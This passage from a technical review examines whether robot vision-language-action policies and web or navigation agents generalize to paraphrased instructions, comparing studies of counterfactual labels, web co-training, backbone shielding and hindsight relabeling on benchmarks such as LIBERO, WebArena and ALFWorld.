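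*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) added 59 tasks to existing LIBERO scenes by changing one part of the command at a time. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Its success rate on the new tasks was 32% when the command concerned a drawer, 29% when it named a different object and 11% when it described the other of two identical bowls. When the command named a new destination, π0.5 failed in all 260 runs. Hou and Zhao recorded only whether the robot completed the task, so some of these failures may have been errors in movement.

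They then wrote programs to demonstrate 16 of the new tasks, with about 150 demonstrations of each, and fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures. Success rates are percentages.

| New tasks in training | Original tasks in training | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the same task | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 1 | the same 5 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 40 | the same 5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0 | the same 16 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
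| 16 | 40 | the same 16 | 26.2 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 40 | all 59 | 21.4 | 22.8 |
| 16 | 40 | all 59 | 21.4 | 20.4 |

The 90% result shows that π0.5 could learn the movement, but not that the policy used the command, because training on a single task makes the command redundant again. Hou and Zhao also attribute the result to memorization. Performance across the 59 tasks barely improved, even though these include the ones in the training data. Success on the original tasks fell to 89.5% when the mixture included 5 new tasks and to 85.5% when it included 16.

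Hou and Zhao's experiment is a poor test of whether counterfactual training generalizes, because the policy largely failed to learn the tasks it was trained on, completing only 6.2% of runs. The scripted demonstrations or the fine-tuning settings could be responsible. Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs have a fundamental difficulty with varied instructions, but their own results make this doubtful, since π0.5 succeeded in 97% of runs on the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene.

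### Using the command without generalizing

Guo and colleagues provide a better test, because their policies did learn the training tasks. They built 75 tasks on only six scenes, with up to 16 tasks per scene, for a scene entropy of 3.78 bits. They also scored intent separately from execution, so a robot got credit for choosing the right object even if it dropped the object.

π0.5 clearly used its commands after this training. Its average intent score was 55.7%, and it fell to 12.3% when the commands were blank. The table shows its intent scores in the two groups of tasks that concern positions and object properties.

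| Test | Positions ("to the left of") | Colour, size and shape |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Objects swapped | 45.5 | 77.5 |
| Familiar words in new combinations | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| Both changes | 44.9 | 34.2 |

Because the policy needed the command to choose the right action during training, it evidently learned to distinguish the trained commands, but it often failed to combine their parts in new ways. Much of its behaviour resembles that of the lookup policy, which uses the command to select a familiar movement.

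More paraphrases helped somewhat once the command was necessary. In a smaller experiment on colour, size and shape, Guo and colleagues raised the number of wordings per task from one to five. Intent rose from 72.8% to 79.0% with swapped objects and from 41.5% to 53.0% with both changes. With new combinations alone, it rose from 31.6% to 37.8% with three wordings but fell back to 32.0% with five. LangForce's training method gave no improvement on these tests. Exaggerating the effect of the command lowered intent even on the training arrangement, from 93.6% to 43.6% at a strength of 1.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a scene permits many tasks, the prediction without a command is mostly a guess and so a poor baseline.

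Chen and colleagues, who described the lookup policy, reverse the CAST approach by keeping the instruction fixed and mirroring the scene, so that the same words require a different movement. This prevents the policy from relying on the command alone, just as counterfactual labels prevent it from relying on the picture alone. The training should help when objects are swapped, but it doesn't add new combinations of words.

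### The cost of finding valid actions

The main objection to counterfactual labels is that each needs a new action. Paraphrases can reuse the recorded actions, but if "put the bowl on the stove" becomes "put the bowl on the plate", the recorded action is wrong and someone has to supply another.

CAST gets its actions from the atomic policy, so part of the work is obtaining that policy. For navigation, the simple commands were easy to compute from the robot's path, but for manipulation, Glossop and colleagues needed a policy that could already follow commands such as "move the corn to the plate".

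In a simulator, software can plan the action for a new instruction, but changing a word in the command isn't enough to create a usable task. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) notes that replacing a "red mug" with another red object can make the description ambiguous, change whether the robot can grasp the object, or break the program that checks for success. Its generator instead designs each scene to support all its intended goals, then derives an instruction, a success check and an action plan from each goal.

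Another approach uses recorded actions as examples of what would be wrong, so it needs no new ones. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) pairs a recorded action with an instruction for a different task and trains a second model to recognize the mismatch. That model's scores become part of a reward for offline reinforcement learning. Some of the actions also suit the instruction they are paired with, since two tasks can begin with the same movement, so the method excludes very similar instructions and treats some other pairs as unlabelled.

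Kondoh and colleagues tested this on the changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO. The average success rate across the four suites was 25% for ordinary π0.5, 31% with offline reinforcement learning alone and 41% with the full method. Mismatched instructions and related additions therefore account for roughly 10 of the 16 points gained. But a mismatch only shows that an action is wrong for an instruction, so the policy must still find the right action among the movements it has learned.

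*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) pairs a new instruction with an action from another recording, in which someone demonstrated the required skill. Training combines the policy's internal representation of that skill with the robot's state from that recording, and the policy must predict the action recorded there. This can teach new combinations of skills, but only if the recordings already contain each skill.

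Collecting real demonstrations may also take less work than the objection implies. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and up to two of each alternative, such as picking up the left cup instead of the middle one. Across the four alternatives, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 runs with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one each and 22 with two each. When they also applied their correction, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30 runs. These samples are small, and the policy had already learned basic skills from a large robot dataset. Each new scene would also need demonstrations of its own alternatives, so the work would still grow with the number of scenes.

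## Training on web data alongside robot data

Web co-training mixes web data into the robot's training. It is meant to avoid the limits of paraphrases, which cover only the wordings a language model wrote, and of counterfactual labels, which need an action for every new command. Developers hope that the policy will still be able to identify a "hot plate" even if every demonstration calls the object a stove.

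There is good evidence that training on web data alongside robot data helps robots find objects whose names never appear in the robot data. The evidence that it helps with new names for familiar objects is much weaker. Later fine-tuning on fixed commands may cancel much of the benefit.

### How a word from the web could affect the robot's movements

A co-trained policy learns from web examples as well as robot demonstrations. A web example might have a photograph of a kitchen, the question "What is beside the sink?" and the answer "a hot plate". Both kinds of example pass through the policy's backbone, the part that began as a vision-language model. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, add the two losses together. In simplified form, the loss for one example is:

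L = m_text L_text + α m_act L_act

L_text measures errors in predicted text, L_act measures errors in predicted actions, and α sets their relative weight. The switches m_text and m_act are 1 or 0 depending on what the example contains. For a web example, m_act = 0.

Web examples teach the policy nothing directly about movement, so they can help only through the backbone. Let h(o, ℓ) be the backbone's internal representation of the observation o and the command ℓ, and let g be the part of the policy that turns this representation into an action. Suppose web training keeps h nearly the same for "switch on the hot plate" and "switch on the stove". If small changes in h make only small changes in g's output, the robot will do nearly the same thing for both commands.

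But g learns only from robot data, so it can use any feature of h that distinguishes the training commands, including traces of their exact words. *APT* (2026) raises this problem for policies with a separate action module, which has no web data of its own and must learn from unbalanced robot data. A policy could then represent the right task but carry out the wrong one, as Yin and Zhang believe happens with paraphrases.

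Discussions of web knowledge often run together three decisions:

1. starting from a model that someone has already trained on web data;
2. continuing to train on web data while the policy learns from robot data;
3. shielding the web-trained weights from the gradients (the corrections that training computes) of a new action module.

Nearly all the VLAs tested on LIBERO start from a web-trained model, including the ones that fail on paraphrases, so starting from one is not enough to make a policy handle rewording. The models differ in whether they keep training on web data and whether they let action gradients reach the backbone. π0 learned from robot data alone after its web-trained start. π0.5 and the policy in *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) continued to learn from web data but let action gradients reach the backbone. Driess and colleagues also used web data, but blocked those gradients.

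### RT-2 and the first comparison

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) established the approach. It represents each robot action as a few tokens, so one model can predict either an answer to a question or a movement. Google DeepMind trained the largest version, with 55 billion parameters, on a mixture of web and robot data for 80,000 steps of 2,048 examples each. *RT-2* calls this co-fine-tuning and compares it with fine-tuning on robot data alone. *MissionGPT* (2024), a paper on robot planning, reports that co-fine-tuning generalized better.

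RT-2 had no separate action module, so web examples trained the same weights that produced the robot's movements. This makes transfer from web data more plausible than in many later policies. But the tests concentrated on reasoning and on recognizing symbols and people. They were meant to show whether the robot could use concepts missing from its demonstrations, not whether it could follow a new phrasing of a task it had practised.

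### What web data contributed to π0.5

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained their policy in two stages. For the first 280,000 steps, they represented every output, including actions, as tokens. They then added an action module with random starting weights and trained for another 80,000 steps.

| Data | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 hours of mobile robots in about 100 homes | yes | yes |
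| Stationary robot arms in many homes | yes | yes |
| Many types of robot in laboratories | yes | no |
| Labels for the steps within a task | yes | some |
| Web captions, questions and answers, and object locations | yes | yes |
| People coaching a robot through a task, one command at a time | no | yes |

Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage came from mobile robots doing household tasks, which is what the developers wanted the policy to do.

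To measure how well π0.5 followed commands, Black and colleagues put five objects on a kitchen counter and told the robot to move one of them. They placed that object further away than the others, so a robot that couldn't interpret the command should choose correctly only about 20% of the time. They repeated the test after leaving out one source of data at a time. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary, gives the results in percent:

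| Training data | Chose the right object, familiar categories | Chose the right object, new categories | Completed the task, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 80 | 74 |
| No laboratory robots | 74 | 67 | 49 |
| No stationary arms in homes | 66 | 33 | 31 |

The new categories included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. Web data clearly helped with categories missing from the robot data but made no difference for those already in it, as expected from the mechanism. Data from other robots mattered more in both cases. Removing web data had no statistically significant effect on performance in whole household tasks, such as putting dishes in a sink.

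The version without web data still chose the right new object 80% of the time. It started from the same web-trained model, so the comparison measures only the benefit of continuing to train on web data. Much of the 80% may come from knowledge the model retained from its earlier web training.

None of this tests paraphrases. A command containing "funnel" requires the robot to connect a new word to a new object, which no training command called by another name. When a command calls a stove a "hot plate", the robot has already been trained to respond to a different word for that object. Web data could be enough for learning the names of new objects and still not be enough for understanding paraphrases.

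One part of π0.5's design might help with rewording. Before moving, the policy writes a short subtask ℓ̂, such as "pick up the pillow", and then acts on that text instead of the user's command ℓ:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

If π0.5 turned an unfamiliar instruction into a subtask worded like its training labels, its action module would never receive the unfamiliar phrasing. Black and colleagues found that web data significantly improved the subtasks π0.5 generated, but they tested this on household chores and did not vary the wording of the instructions.

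### Shielding the backbone

A new action module starts with random weights, so its early errors carry little information about what the backbone should represent. Driess and colleagues argue that the gradients from these errors damage what the backbone learned from the web. When they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, for example, it picked up a piece of trash.

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the action module read the backbone's representations but prevents its errors from changing the backbone. Let θ_b be the backbone's weights and θ_a the action module's. For a robot example, the loss is roughly:

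L = L_text(θ_b) + α L_act(θ_a, sg(h(θ_b)))

The stop-gradient operator sg leaves its input unchanged when the policy computes an action, but its output counts as a constant during training. Therefore ∂L_act/∂θ_b = 0, which *FineART* (2026) derives for each layer of the network. The backbone must still learn about robots, so L_text includes predicting the recorded action as tokens. Without that, the stop-gradient would amount to freezing the backbone, and Driess and colleagues' policies with frozen backbones scored 0%.

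In a test of putting named items in a drawer, the shielded policy followed commands better than π0 and an unshielded version. In a table-clearing test, however, an unshielded policy also followed commands well if its training included web data. Removing the web data hurt the unshielded policy most. Shielding and web data therefore seem to be partial substitutes, although Driess and colleagues ran only ten trials per task for each policy.

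They add that language following remained "far from perfect", probably because correlations in the training data still let the policy ignore its command. Protecting the model's pretrained knowledge can't fix this problem, because it doesn't make the command any more necessary for fitting the demonstrations.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest controlled comparison. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 policies on different data mixtures and evaluated them in 58,000 simulated runs and 2,835 real ones. Image-and-text data and data from other robots both substantially improved language following and performance on unseen tasks, and combining useful sources helped further. Training on robot data alone weakened the backbone's performance on ordinary vision-and-language tests, and co-training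 restored it.

Adding discretized actions as an extra prediction target gave no statistically significant benefit. This doesn't contradict Driess and colleagues, because their method uses discretized actions in place of the gradients from the action module, not in addition to them.

Much of the text in Lin and colleagues' study was also closer to robotics than ordinary web data is. The standard image-and-text sets were largely questions about where objects are, and other text consisted of GPT-5's descriptions of what robots and people were doing in recordings. The study is strong evidence for training on language tasks alongside actions, but less direct evidence that web captions teach a robot synonyms.

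### "Switch on the hot plate"

π0.5 had web data in both stages of training, so it should be a favourable case. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested the version that had gone through further fine-tuning on the fixed commands of LIBERO's four standard suites. It turned on a stove in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 56 points.

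"Hot plate" is an awkward synonym, because "plate" names a different object in the Goal suite and several other tasks. A policy that matched commands by shared words could select the wrong one. That explanation can't account for the result for "dish", and it's hard to reconcile with Kurihara and Sunamoto's finding that another policy, GR00T N1.7, usually went to the right bowl when they replaced "stove" with a synonym. Some policies evidently retain knowledge of some synonyms.

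Watts and Cui also compared ten tasks from the fine-tuning data with 18 LIBERO tasks outside it. A vision-language model wrote convoluted versions of the commands and, separately, searched for the wording that worked best. Success rates are percentages.

| Wording | Fine-tuned tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original command | 97 | 52 |
| Convoluted rewording | 47 | 48 |
| Best wording found | 99 | 66 |

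Convoluted wording lowered scores by 50 points on the fine-tuned tasks and had no measurable effect on the others. Ordinary rewording lowered them much less. In a related test on ten fine-tuned tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of runs with rephrasings a person might use.

The steady score on the other tasks probably doesn't reflect better understanding. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where training has taught it to. It may complete about half of these tasks because it can infer the task from the scene, and fail the rest however the user phrases them. Giving the policy wrong instructions would test this. The command must have some effect, since Watts and Cui found that the best wording raised success by 14 points on starting positions different from those used in the search.

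The individual word comparisons need more caution. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of phrases at a significance level of 0.05 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they note that about 21 differences would appear significant by chance. They also grouped the phrases into sets whose phrases differed by one edit. Of the 23 sets with a significant gap, they removed eight in which the phrase that did worse could have referred to more than one object.

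Chance can't explain the main pattern. On fine-tuned tasks, 44% of the pairs showed a significant gap of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on the other tasks, which is about what chance alone might produce. The 98-point gap for "hot plate", with 50 runs per phrase, is also far too large to be due to chance, even among 426 comparisons. But it was found by searching for extreme cases, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a typical synonym.

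In one of the extreme cases, π0.5 succeeded in every run with the command "fire up the stove" but in only 6% with "turn on the stove", even though the second is a training command in the Goal suite. π0.5 rarely fails on that suite, so the low score probably comes from a different scene with a stove. If so, the familiar command may have triggered movements that π0.5 had learned elsewhere.

### Does fine-tuning undo the benefit?

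Watts and Cui's results are consistent with fine-tuning having undone some of the benefit of web data, but they don't establish that it did. Nobody tested π0.5 on the same synonyms before the LIBERO fine-tuning, and it may never have connected "hot plate" to the movements that turn on a stove.

An obvious precaution is to keep the web data and the shield during fine-tuning. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests this with VLA-Adapter, a small policy that doesn't need earlier training on large robot datasets. The table gives success rates (%) on reworded commands from two benchmarks.

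| Method of fine-tuning | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Frozen backbone | 56.0 | 41.5 |
| Co-training with a shielded backbone | 53.6 | 61.5 |
| Anchor-Align, their own method | 97.0 | 87.2 |

Surprisingly, co-training with a shield did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning, though this result may not apply to larger policies. Dalal and colleagues implemented the shielded method themselves as a comparison for Anchor-Align, using a backbone with only half a billion parameters. That backbone also had to learn what a robot needs from the benchmark's demonstrations, whereas Driess and colleagues had data from many robots. A shield could do more harm when there is less robot data to shape the backbone in other ways.

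Anchor-Align keeps a frozen copy of the original vision-language model and penalizes the backbone when its internal representations drift from the copy's. It also turns each recorded movement into a word such as "left" and trains the backbone to predict that word from the same image. This addresses a weakness of web co-training, which applies the text loss and the action loss to different images, so a policy can predict "left" while moving right. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning on reworded commands were modest, at 5.9 and 2.1 points.

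Dalal and colleagues believe that ordinary fine-tuning erases knowledge from the backbone. On a real arm, a policy that had learned to pick up a green mug reached for the green mug in 90% of runs when told to pick up a pink one. But if training never required the policy to use colour, it could make this mistake even with its knowledge of colour intact. Yin and Zhang note that VLA-Adapter's design already limits changes to the backbone, yet its success drops sharply on the harder rewordings of LIBERO-Para. Protecting the backbone's knowledge evidently doesn't ensure that the action module will use it.

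Changing the optimizer can also help preserve instruction following. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fine-tunes a policy on unchanged data with an optimizer that favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. On three benchmarks, this raised success on commands for a different task in a familiar scene by 56% to 217% in relative terms. Some of the damage from fine-tuning therefore depends on which of the solutions that fit the demonstrations training finds. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) proposes changing the data instead, by mixing in examples from the earlier training that resemble the new tasks.

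### General models with no robot training

If fine-tuning on fixed commands causes the problem, a model with no robot training should avoid it. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model in September, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra. The model received camera images, the positions of two simulated arms and a command, and replied with positions for the grippers. Ordinary software with no learned policy planned the path to each position.

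The RoboDojo benchmark has 42 tasks, and Astra attempted each 50 times. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of π0.5 and DM0.5, the best of 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard.

| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.5 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Open-ended, or specified by language or images | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 5.5 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 14.7 |

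Astra did best where the robot had to work out what the user wanted. It stacked blocks according to a description in 40% of runs, compared with 2.7% for the best robot policy. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59.3% of runs. Two other general models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, succeeded in less than 2% of runs overall, so web-scale training alone doesn't produce this ability. On real robots, Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment, and the researchers stopped the tests.

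They did not test wording, because their six disturbances altered the camera images, the coordinates or the movements and left the commands unchanged. Astra would probably cope with "hot plate", given its results on language tasks, but there is no measured drop in success from paraphrasing, and no language share, to confirm this. LIBERO would have been little use for measuring either with earlier general models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a July evaluation by Anthropic in which such models completed at most 5.5% of its forty standard tasks, so paraphrasing could hardly have lowered their success rate.

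The RoboDojo prompts would also need changing. With each command, Astra received a written description of the task and its scoring that the robot policies did not get. Rewording the command would reveal little if the description still explained the task in plain terms.

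## Relabeling for navigation and software agents

Unlike a robot arm that someone has to steer, an agent that plays a game, moves through a scanned building or operates a website can easily record its own behaviour. A language model can then write an instruction for each recording. Because the agent trains on new instructions and new behaviour together, it is hard to tell whether it has become better at understanding language or has just practised on more routes and pages.

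### Relabeling failed episodes in games

Hindsight relabeling was first used in reinforcement learning to deal with scarce rewards. An agent that is rewarded only for completing its instruction learns almost nothing while it keeps failing. Let f(s, g) be 1 if state s fulfils instruction g, and 0 otherwise. If an episode ends in state s_T with f(s_T, g) = 0, the learner finds another instruction g′ with f(s_T, g′) = 1 and stores a second copy of the episode as a success under g′.

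*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) applied relabeling to instructions in English. In rooms built with the video game Doom, an agent told "Go to the armor" might walk to a blue torch instead. A program with access to the game's internal state would then relabel the episode "Go to blue torch". With seven objects, agents trained this way succeeded in about 80% of episodes, compared with 8% or less without relabeling.

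The researchers also replaced each sentence with an arbitrary code. For instructions that named one object, the codes worked as well as the sentences, much as bare task labels later did in Liu and colleagues' LIBERO experiment. When instructions could combine two objects, agents given codes succeeded in 24% of episodes, while the best agents given sentences succeeded in 97%. The latter also succeeded in 83% of episodes with instructions that were not in their training data. An agent that only looked up whole instructions would probably have failed in these episodes, so the agents seem to have learned what parts of the sentences meant.

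Most environments have no program that can describe what an agent achieved, so *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained a second network to write the new instructions, using the agent's own successes as examples. The agent had to fetch objects described by size, shade, colour and type. The network began relabeling failures after 1,000 successes, when its instructions were right about 20% of the time, and its accuracy later reached 78%. The agent ended up nearly as good as one trained with perfect labels, which chose the right object about 40% of the time. Without relabeling, success stayed near 10%.

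In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues corrupted each of the four attributes with probability 0.5. Only about 6% (0.5⁴) of the new instructions were then entirely correct, yet the agent performed 80% as well as it did with perfect labels. Errors did more harm in DIAL, perhaps because they were less random.

### Writing directions for new routes

Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used relabeling for agents that follow directions through scanned buildings. People had written directions for 7,189 routes. A "speaker" model learned to write directions for a route, and a "follower" model learned to choose a route from directions. The speaker then described 178,000 new routes through the training buildings. The follower trained on these, then trained further on the human directions.

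In unseen buildings, the follower's success rate rose from 19.9% to 24.6%. The gain was between 4.3 and 5.1 points with or without two other improvements. With a quarter of the added data, the success rate was 22.8%. The added data included both new routes and new directions, and no version added new directions to the old routes alone, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The speaker was more useful as a judge. During testing, the follower proposed up to 40 routes r for the directions d, and the system chose the one with the highest value of:

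P_S(d | r)^λ P_F(r | d)^(1−λ), with λ = 0.95

P_S is the probability that the speaker would write those directions for that route, and P_F is the follower's probability for the route. Searching for routes with both probabilities raised success in unseen buildings from 24.6% to 39.3%. The same search without the speaker's score reached 30.5%, so checking how well the directions described each route added about nine points. Although the follower had trained on 178,000 of the speaker's descriptions, it evidently hadn't learned everything the speaker had about how words relate to routes.

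*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) combines the two ideas. A vision-language model writes directions for the path the agent took during reinforcement learning, and a further step checks the meaning of those directions.

### How a web agent gets its training tasks

A language model can invent tasks for a website from its home page, but many will be impossible, such as deleting a post that the user doesn't control. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by having the agent act first and writing the task afterward. A language model explored a site in the role of an imagined user. After every four actions, the same model wrote an instruction that would explain the actions so far, then judged whether they fulfilled it. If they didn't, the episode ended. For each instruction that passed, the model went back over the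 recorded actions and, knowing the goal, chose a suitable action at each step.

The method in *OS-Genesis* (2024) starts from a single action. A model compares the screens before and after a click and writes a small task, such as "click the dropdown to display options", then a larger one that might include it, such as "configure application settings". In *Learn-by-interact* (2025), Su, Sun and colleagues instead had a model summarize whole interaction histories as instructions. They report that this improved training by up to 14.0%.

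Wang, Hao and Yang (2026), in *SynWeaver*, built on these methods. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. **Map the site.** A crawler tries the links, buttons and forms, skipping those that do the same thing as ones it has already tried. On five sites, it kept 559 distinct page states and 794 transitions between them.
2. **Study the pages.** Gemini 3 Flash describes the pages and what each action changes. The small model that will become the agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, trains on 3,500 examples of this kind.
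3. **Propose a task.** The small model looks at one transition and writes a larger task that could include it.
4. **Attempt and revise it.** Gemini 3 Flash tries to do the task on the site. If the task lacks a detail, conflicts with the site or leads nowhere, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites it. Gemini 3.1 Pro can also delete or reorder recorded steps. In one example, it changed a task that asked about a nonexistent review.
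5. **Filter the results.** Software checks that each recording ends with an explicit completion, stays within a step limit and doesn't get stuck in repetition. Gemini 3.1 Pro repairs the failures where it can, and the pipeline discards the rest.
6. **Train the agent.** The small model learns to predict each next action in the 822 remaining pairs of tasks and recordings.

*AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar pipeline but gave the task-writing model the whole path to a page, not just the last action. A language model scored each pair of task and path from 1 to 5, and the pipeline kept those that scored at least 3. An agent then carried out each task again to produce a cleaner recording.

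All three teams tested their agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. Success rates are percentages.

| Team | Model trained | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 812 | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| Faisal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 194 | 9.4 | 24.2 |
| Wang, Hao and Yang | Qwen3-VL-8B | 226 | 12.0 | 19.9 |

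The teams used different tasks and models, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. These agents are also weak by current standards. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 73.9% for its best model on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena.

### Better language or more pages?

Practice on the test sites can't explain all of these gains. Murty and colleagues trained an agent only on live websites, and it rose from 1.0% to 9.5% on WebArena. The agent trained on WebArena's own sites reached 16.3%, so 8.5 points of its 15.3-point gain could be achieved without practice on those sites. Wang, Hao and Yang tested their agent on nine live sites outside its training data, and its success rate rose from 13.4% to 27.1%.

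Better understanding of instructions is only one possible reason for such transfer. The agents may also have learned to issue valid commands, use search boxes or stop when finished. A model that starts at 1% probably lacks some of these basic skills.

Other comparisons show that the quality of the recorded actions matters. In a smaller experiment on eight complex tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of artificial web pages, Murty and colleagues kept the instructions from exploration but had a model carry them out again. Agents trained on the new recordings earned an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.48 for the original recordings. The wording of the instructions can't explain this difference, since it was the same in both cases. Faisal and colleagues found that an agent trained on raw exploration succeeded in three of 26 forum tasks (12%), while one trained on the cleaner recordings succeeded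 in nine (35%). They attribute the gap partly to scrolling, which the agent did not do while exploring.

Wang, Hao and Yang also trained one version only on the page descriptions, which succeeded in 14.2% of WebArena tasks, and another only on the tasks and recordings, which succeeded in 18.6%. The full method succeeded in 19.9%. Knowing the pages alone was apparently not enough, but the agent learned about tasks and pages together from the recordings. Removing the final filter lowered success to 14.6%, the largest drop from removing any one part. Even that drop is only 12 of 226 tasks and could be due to chance.

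None of these comparisons varies the number of wordings while keeping the recordings fixed. Many tasks can start from the same web page, so an agent has to use its instruction to fit the training data, as in LIBERO's Goal suite. This should help it tell different requests apart, but it does less to teach it that two wordings can mean the same thing, because a recording usually comes with only one. When Wang, Hao and Yang generated more tasks from a transition, they asked for distinct tasks rather than paraphrases.

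The wording from these pipelines may encourage shortcuts. Wang, Hao and Yang warn that repeatedly rewriting a task to fit its recording can turn it into a list of steps. One task from Faisal and colleagues begins "Sort the forum submissions list by selecting the 'New' option", though a user would more likely ask for the latest posts. An agent trained on many tasks like this could do well by matching words in the instruction to labels on the page. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels failed runs, tries to prevent this by prompting a model to write a plausible user request in the style of the original. A second model then rejects any request that the recording doesn't fully support.

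### Do these agents handle rewording?

A search of arXiv papers from 2025 and 2026 on WebArena, OSWorld (desktop tasks), AndroidWorld (phone tasks) and indoor navigation found no test that reworded the tasks of an agent trained on relabeled recordings. *ACTRCE*, an older paper, includes such a test. When Chan and colleagues replaced one word in each trained instruction with a synonym the agent had never seen, its success rate fell from 80% to 66%. The agent was fairly robust to the change, but this may be due to its sentence encoder, which had learned from ordinary text and stayed fixed during training.

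The most informative recent test covers agents trained on fixed templates. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) adapted the LIBERO-Para rewordings to ALFWorld, a text-only household game, making 6,554 paraphrases of 226 instructions such as "put a book in sidetable". Every model tested lost between 21% and 52% of its success rate on the paraphrases. The best agent's success rate fell from 95.8% to 61.8%, and its lead over a general model twice its size shrank from 13.7 points to 1.7.

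As with the robots, renaming objects lowered success the most. Adding a word, as in "hardcover book", made little difference, but with synonyms such as "novel" and "end table", agents with seven billion parameters typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. The agents still recognized the synonyms. When Kim, Song and colleagues gave them a list of all the game's object names, they matched the synonym to the right one nearly 80% of the time, about as often as before their training in the game. During play, however, the fine-tuned agents used over 90% of their opportunities to take a visible target when the instruction gave its original name, but only 20 to 56% when it gave a synonym.

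This resembles Yin and Zhang's account of robots that represent the right task but act on the wrong one. Another explanation is that the agent is reasonably uncertain. When it finds a "book" while looking for a "novel", an object called "novel" could still be in an unopened drawer. Kim, Song and colleagues wrote a program that estimates when further searching is unlikely to find a closer match, then replaces the user's word with the closest name seen so far. It raised the best agent's success rate on the paraphrases to 77.4% without retraining.

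Other studies come close to a rewording test. *BiGrounder* (2026) describes three checked paraphrases for each of 564 screen elements, but these test whether a model can find an element, not whether it can complete a task. *ElderBench* (2026) reports that agents do worse on indirect or incomplete requests from older adults, such as "I can't see it, make it bigger", but those requests may also involve harder tasks. *StressWeb* (2026) and *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) examine changes to the website or phone screen instead of the instruction.

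Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do define a score for paraphrases, which they apply to general models:

R = min(success with paraphrases / success with original instructions, 1)

An agent that ignored its instruction would score 1, so the measure needs to be used with a test that gives the agent the wrong instruction. Because the score is capped at 1, it also can't show when the paraphrases work better than the originals.

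A rewrite can raise an agent's success rate by adding information. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote OSWorld tasks to state what the automatic scoring required, and GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. Their results also show why a rewording test needs repeated runs. With the original instructions, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of runs on average but completed only 45.4% of the tasks on all three attempts. Running each wording only once would therefore make many tasks look sensitive to paraphrasing when the agent was merely inconsistent.

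## Testing for meaning after augmentation

Training on paraphrases can raise a policy's success on paraphrases it has never seen, as it did when Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA on withheld phrasings. The policy could improve because it follows meaning, or because it matches each new command to the most similar wording it knows and the added paraphrases give it more wordings to match. Telling these explanations apart requires commands whose closest known wording belongs to the wrong task.

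In the Goal suite, "put the bowl on the hot plate" is such a command if "hot plate" means the stove. Suppose a policy measures the similarity of two commands by dividing the number of words they share by the number of words in both combined. Each shared word counts once, except "the", which counts twice because it is repeated.

| Training command | Shared words | Combined words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
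| "put the bowl on the plate" | 6 | 7 | 0.86 |
| "put the bowl on the stove" | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |

This policy would put the bowl on the plate, and training on more paraphrases might not correct the mistake. Even if the training data paired "place the bowl on the hot plate" with the stove, that wording would score only 6/8, or 0.75, and the plate command would still be the closer match.

Real policies don't count words, and a VLA's language model may represent "hot plate" and "stove" similarly. A lookup policy that used this representation would pass the test, so the example detects only policies that match instructions by surface features. π0.5 may be such a policy, since it almost never turned on the stove when told to "switch on the hot plate".

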